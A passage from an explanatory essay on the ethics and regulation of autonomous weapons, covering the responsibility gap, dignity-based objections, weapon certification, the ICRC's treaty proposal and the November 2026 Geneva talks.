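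Others look for a responsible person inside the armed forces. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the chain of command can solve the problem. Champagne and Tonkens propose in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that someone of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. The victims' families would then have someone to hold responsible, but that person might have done nothing wrong.

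Hinds told NPR that the commander remains accountable, which suggests that the ICRC doesn't see quite the same gap. In its legal paper, the ICRC says the difficulty is that commanders must judge, before launch, whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful. They can do this for a drone that hunts warships for an hour in an empty stretch of sea, but it is much harder for one that searches a city for a week.

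### Whether a machine should decide to kill

Other critics think a machine should not make the decision to kill even if someone accepts the blame. In a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, then the special rapporteur on unlawful killings, argued that machines, which have no morality and cannot die, should not have the power of life and death over people. A year earlier, the philosopher Peter Asaro had compared lawful killing with a court's decision to punish. He argued that both require human judgement, and that people have a duty not to hand that judgement to a machine.

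These arguments would apply even to a drone that never made a mistake, so no test result can refute them. But in the imagined case, insisting on human judgement would mean 40 more wrongful attacks in every 10,000 than using the drone, and people who live near the front line might reasonably prefer the drone. Asaro's comparison suggests a reply, since few people would let a computer convict defendants without a hearing, even if it convicted fewer innocent people than juries do. However, an enemy soldier doesn't get a hearing from a human attacker either.

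It is also hard to explain why the objection applies to autonomous weapons but not to older ones. Sparrow (2016) argued in *Robots and respect* that autonomous weapons fail to show respect for the enemy. A response with the same main title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), calls this difference illusory. An artillery crew can shell a grid square on a map without seeing anyone there, and it gives the people under the shells no more individual attention than a drone would. The best answer is probably that the crew chose the place and time and could have stopped firing, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon may not know where or when it will strike.

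Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser have argued that a machine can't act for the right reasons, even when it does the right thing. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects both this argument and Sparrow's responsibility gap, and describes them as *pro tanto* objections, which count against the weapon but could be outweighed by other considerations. Forty fewer wrongful attacks might be enough to outweigh them. Someone who thinks the duty is absolute would disagree, and no experiment could settle that disagreement.

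Better technology doesn't weaken a limit based on dignity, but a leader who rejects the moral argument has no other reason to keep it.

### Whether certification makes the weapon respectable

Passing a test could also make a weapon seem more acceptable than it is. An exporter can advertise that the weapon is certified, and a commander whose drone has destroyed a bus can point out that the government had approved the drone. Supporters of the cluster munition ban had a similar worry about technical standards.

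The usual reply is that armies will use autonomous weapons anyway, so it is better to test them. This has some merit. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that campaigners themselves say such weapons have already been in trials or use in Ukraine and Gaza. Simpson and Müller thought the landmine treaty undermined this kind of argument because it showed that countries could agree to give up a useful weapon, but they wrote before five countries left the treaty. Most members have stayed, so it isn't inevitable that every country will use autonomous weapons. The reply is more convincing for countries that expect to fight soon.

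Careful wording could reduce the problem. A certificate might list the targets and conditions for which a drone had met its standard, and state that the drone was not approved for any others. An exporter would find this less useful than a certificate that said "certified safe". The certificate could also state that passing does not make any particular attack lawful.

### The Red Cross proposal

Governments don't have to choose between prohibitions and tests. The ICRC wants a treaty that bans two types of autonomous weapon and restricts the rest:

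| Weapons covered | Proposed rule | Could better technology satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict or explain | Ban | Yes, by making the weapon more predictable |
| Weapons designed or used to attack people directly | Ban | No |
| All others | Attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships | No |
| All others | Limits on time, area and scale, and no use where civilians are present | No, though tests could help to set the limits |
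| All others | Human supervision and a way to stop the weapon in time | Partly, because engineers can build and test the controls |

The ban on unpredictable weapons is partly a test requirement. Judging whether a drone is predictable requires watching what it does, and judging whether it is "sufficiently" predictable requires a threshold, as does "sufficient confidence" in the Pentagon's directive. The ICRC (2019) noted that civilian standards for industrial robots, autopilots and self-driving cars already set strict requirements for predictability and reliability.

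The rule's effect depends on what "predict" and "explain" mean. After enough trials without an error, testers can predict how rarely a drone will err under the same conditions, but they may not know why it chose a particular vehicle. If statistical prediction is enough, the rule is an ordinary test requirement and better drones will pass. If testers must also explain each choice, the rule would exclude many weapons that rely on machine learning, however well they performed. In its paper, the ICRC leans towards the stricter reading. It doubts that a commander could properly anticipate the effects of a complex drone swarm from probabilities alone, and it regards a weapon that keeps learning after launch as probably indiscriminate by nature.

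The ban on attacking people directly deals with several of the objections. Passing a test would not exempt a drone from the ban, and nobody would have to teach one to recognise surrender. But tanks and warships have crews. A weapon that is allowed to attack a tank but not a soldier beside it will still kill the people inside, without anyone having chosen that tank. The ICRC (2021) quotes its own earlier finding that ethical concerns could limit even weapons aimed at equipment, depending on the danger to human life. The proposal therefore only partly answers the dignity objection, probably because banning attacks on any occupied vehicle would rule out much of what armies want.

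The ICRC also considers the most successful bans to be those that countries adopted before anyone had used the weapon in battle, such as the bans on certain exploding bullets in 1868 and on blinding lasers in 1995. Simpson and Müller's explanation is that people find it easier to forgo a future gain than to give up something they already have. A test requirement may therefore make a later ban harder, because it encourages manufacturers to keep improving the weapon until it passes. By then the army has paid for the weapon and made plans to use it.

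### The talks in Geneva

In 2023 the UN and the Red Cross jointly called the targeting of humans by autonomous machines a moral line that nobody should cross (Global Issues, *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). Countries have discussed rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with protocols on landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

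The members met in Geneva for a week in November 2026. The ICRC wanted them to draft binding rules within a year, and the UN secretary-general and Pope Leo supported this. On the first day Russia objected to the agenda. The United States then proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines. Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates had to negotiate informally.

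According to Stanciuc, two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria wanted firmer rules but softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

Under a compromise announced on 21 November 2026, a group of government experts will "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons and report back in 2028. Countries have agreed to start drafting rules, but not on whether the rules will be binding. The ICRC said it regretted the outcome, and one campaigner called it a "nothing burger". Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told NPR that autonomous weapons were likely to spread in the meantime, because individuals and criminal groups can easily buy or build some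 of them. Three days after the deal, ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of war beyond human control (Spoljaric 2026, *ICRC president*).

The talks provide little evidence that technical wording wins over reluctant governments. The United States and Russia resisted binding rules in general, so they would probably have opposed a binding test requirement much as they opposed a ban. But nobody seems to have offered them a treaty that contained only test requirements, so they might find one easier to accept.

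The experts could draft such a text, or one closer to the ICRC's proposal, by 2028, but Russia could block either under the same consensus rule. Supporters of a ban could then negotiate their own treaty elsewhere, as happened with landmines and cluster munitions. That treaty would bind only the countries that joined, and the ones most likely to build autonomous weapons would probably stay out.
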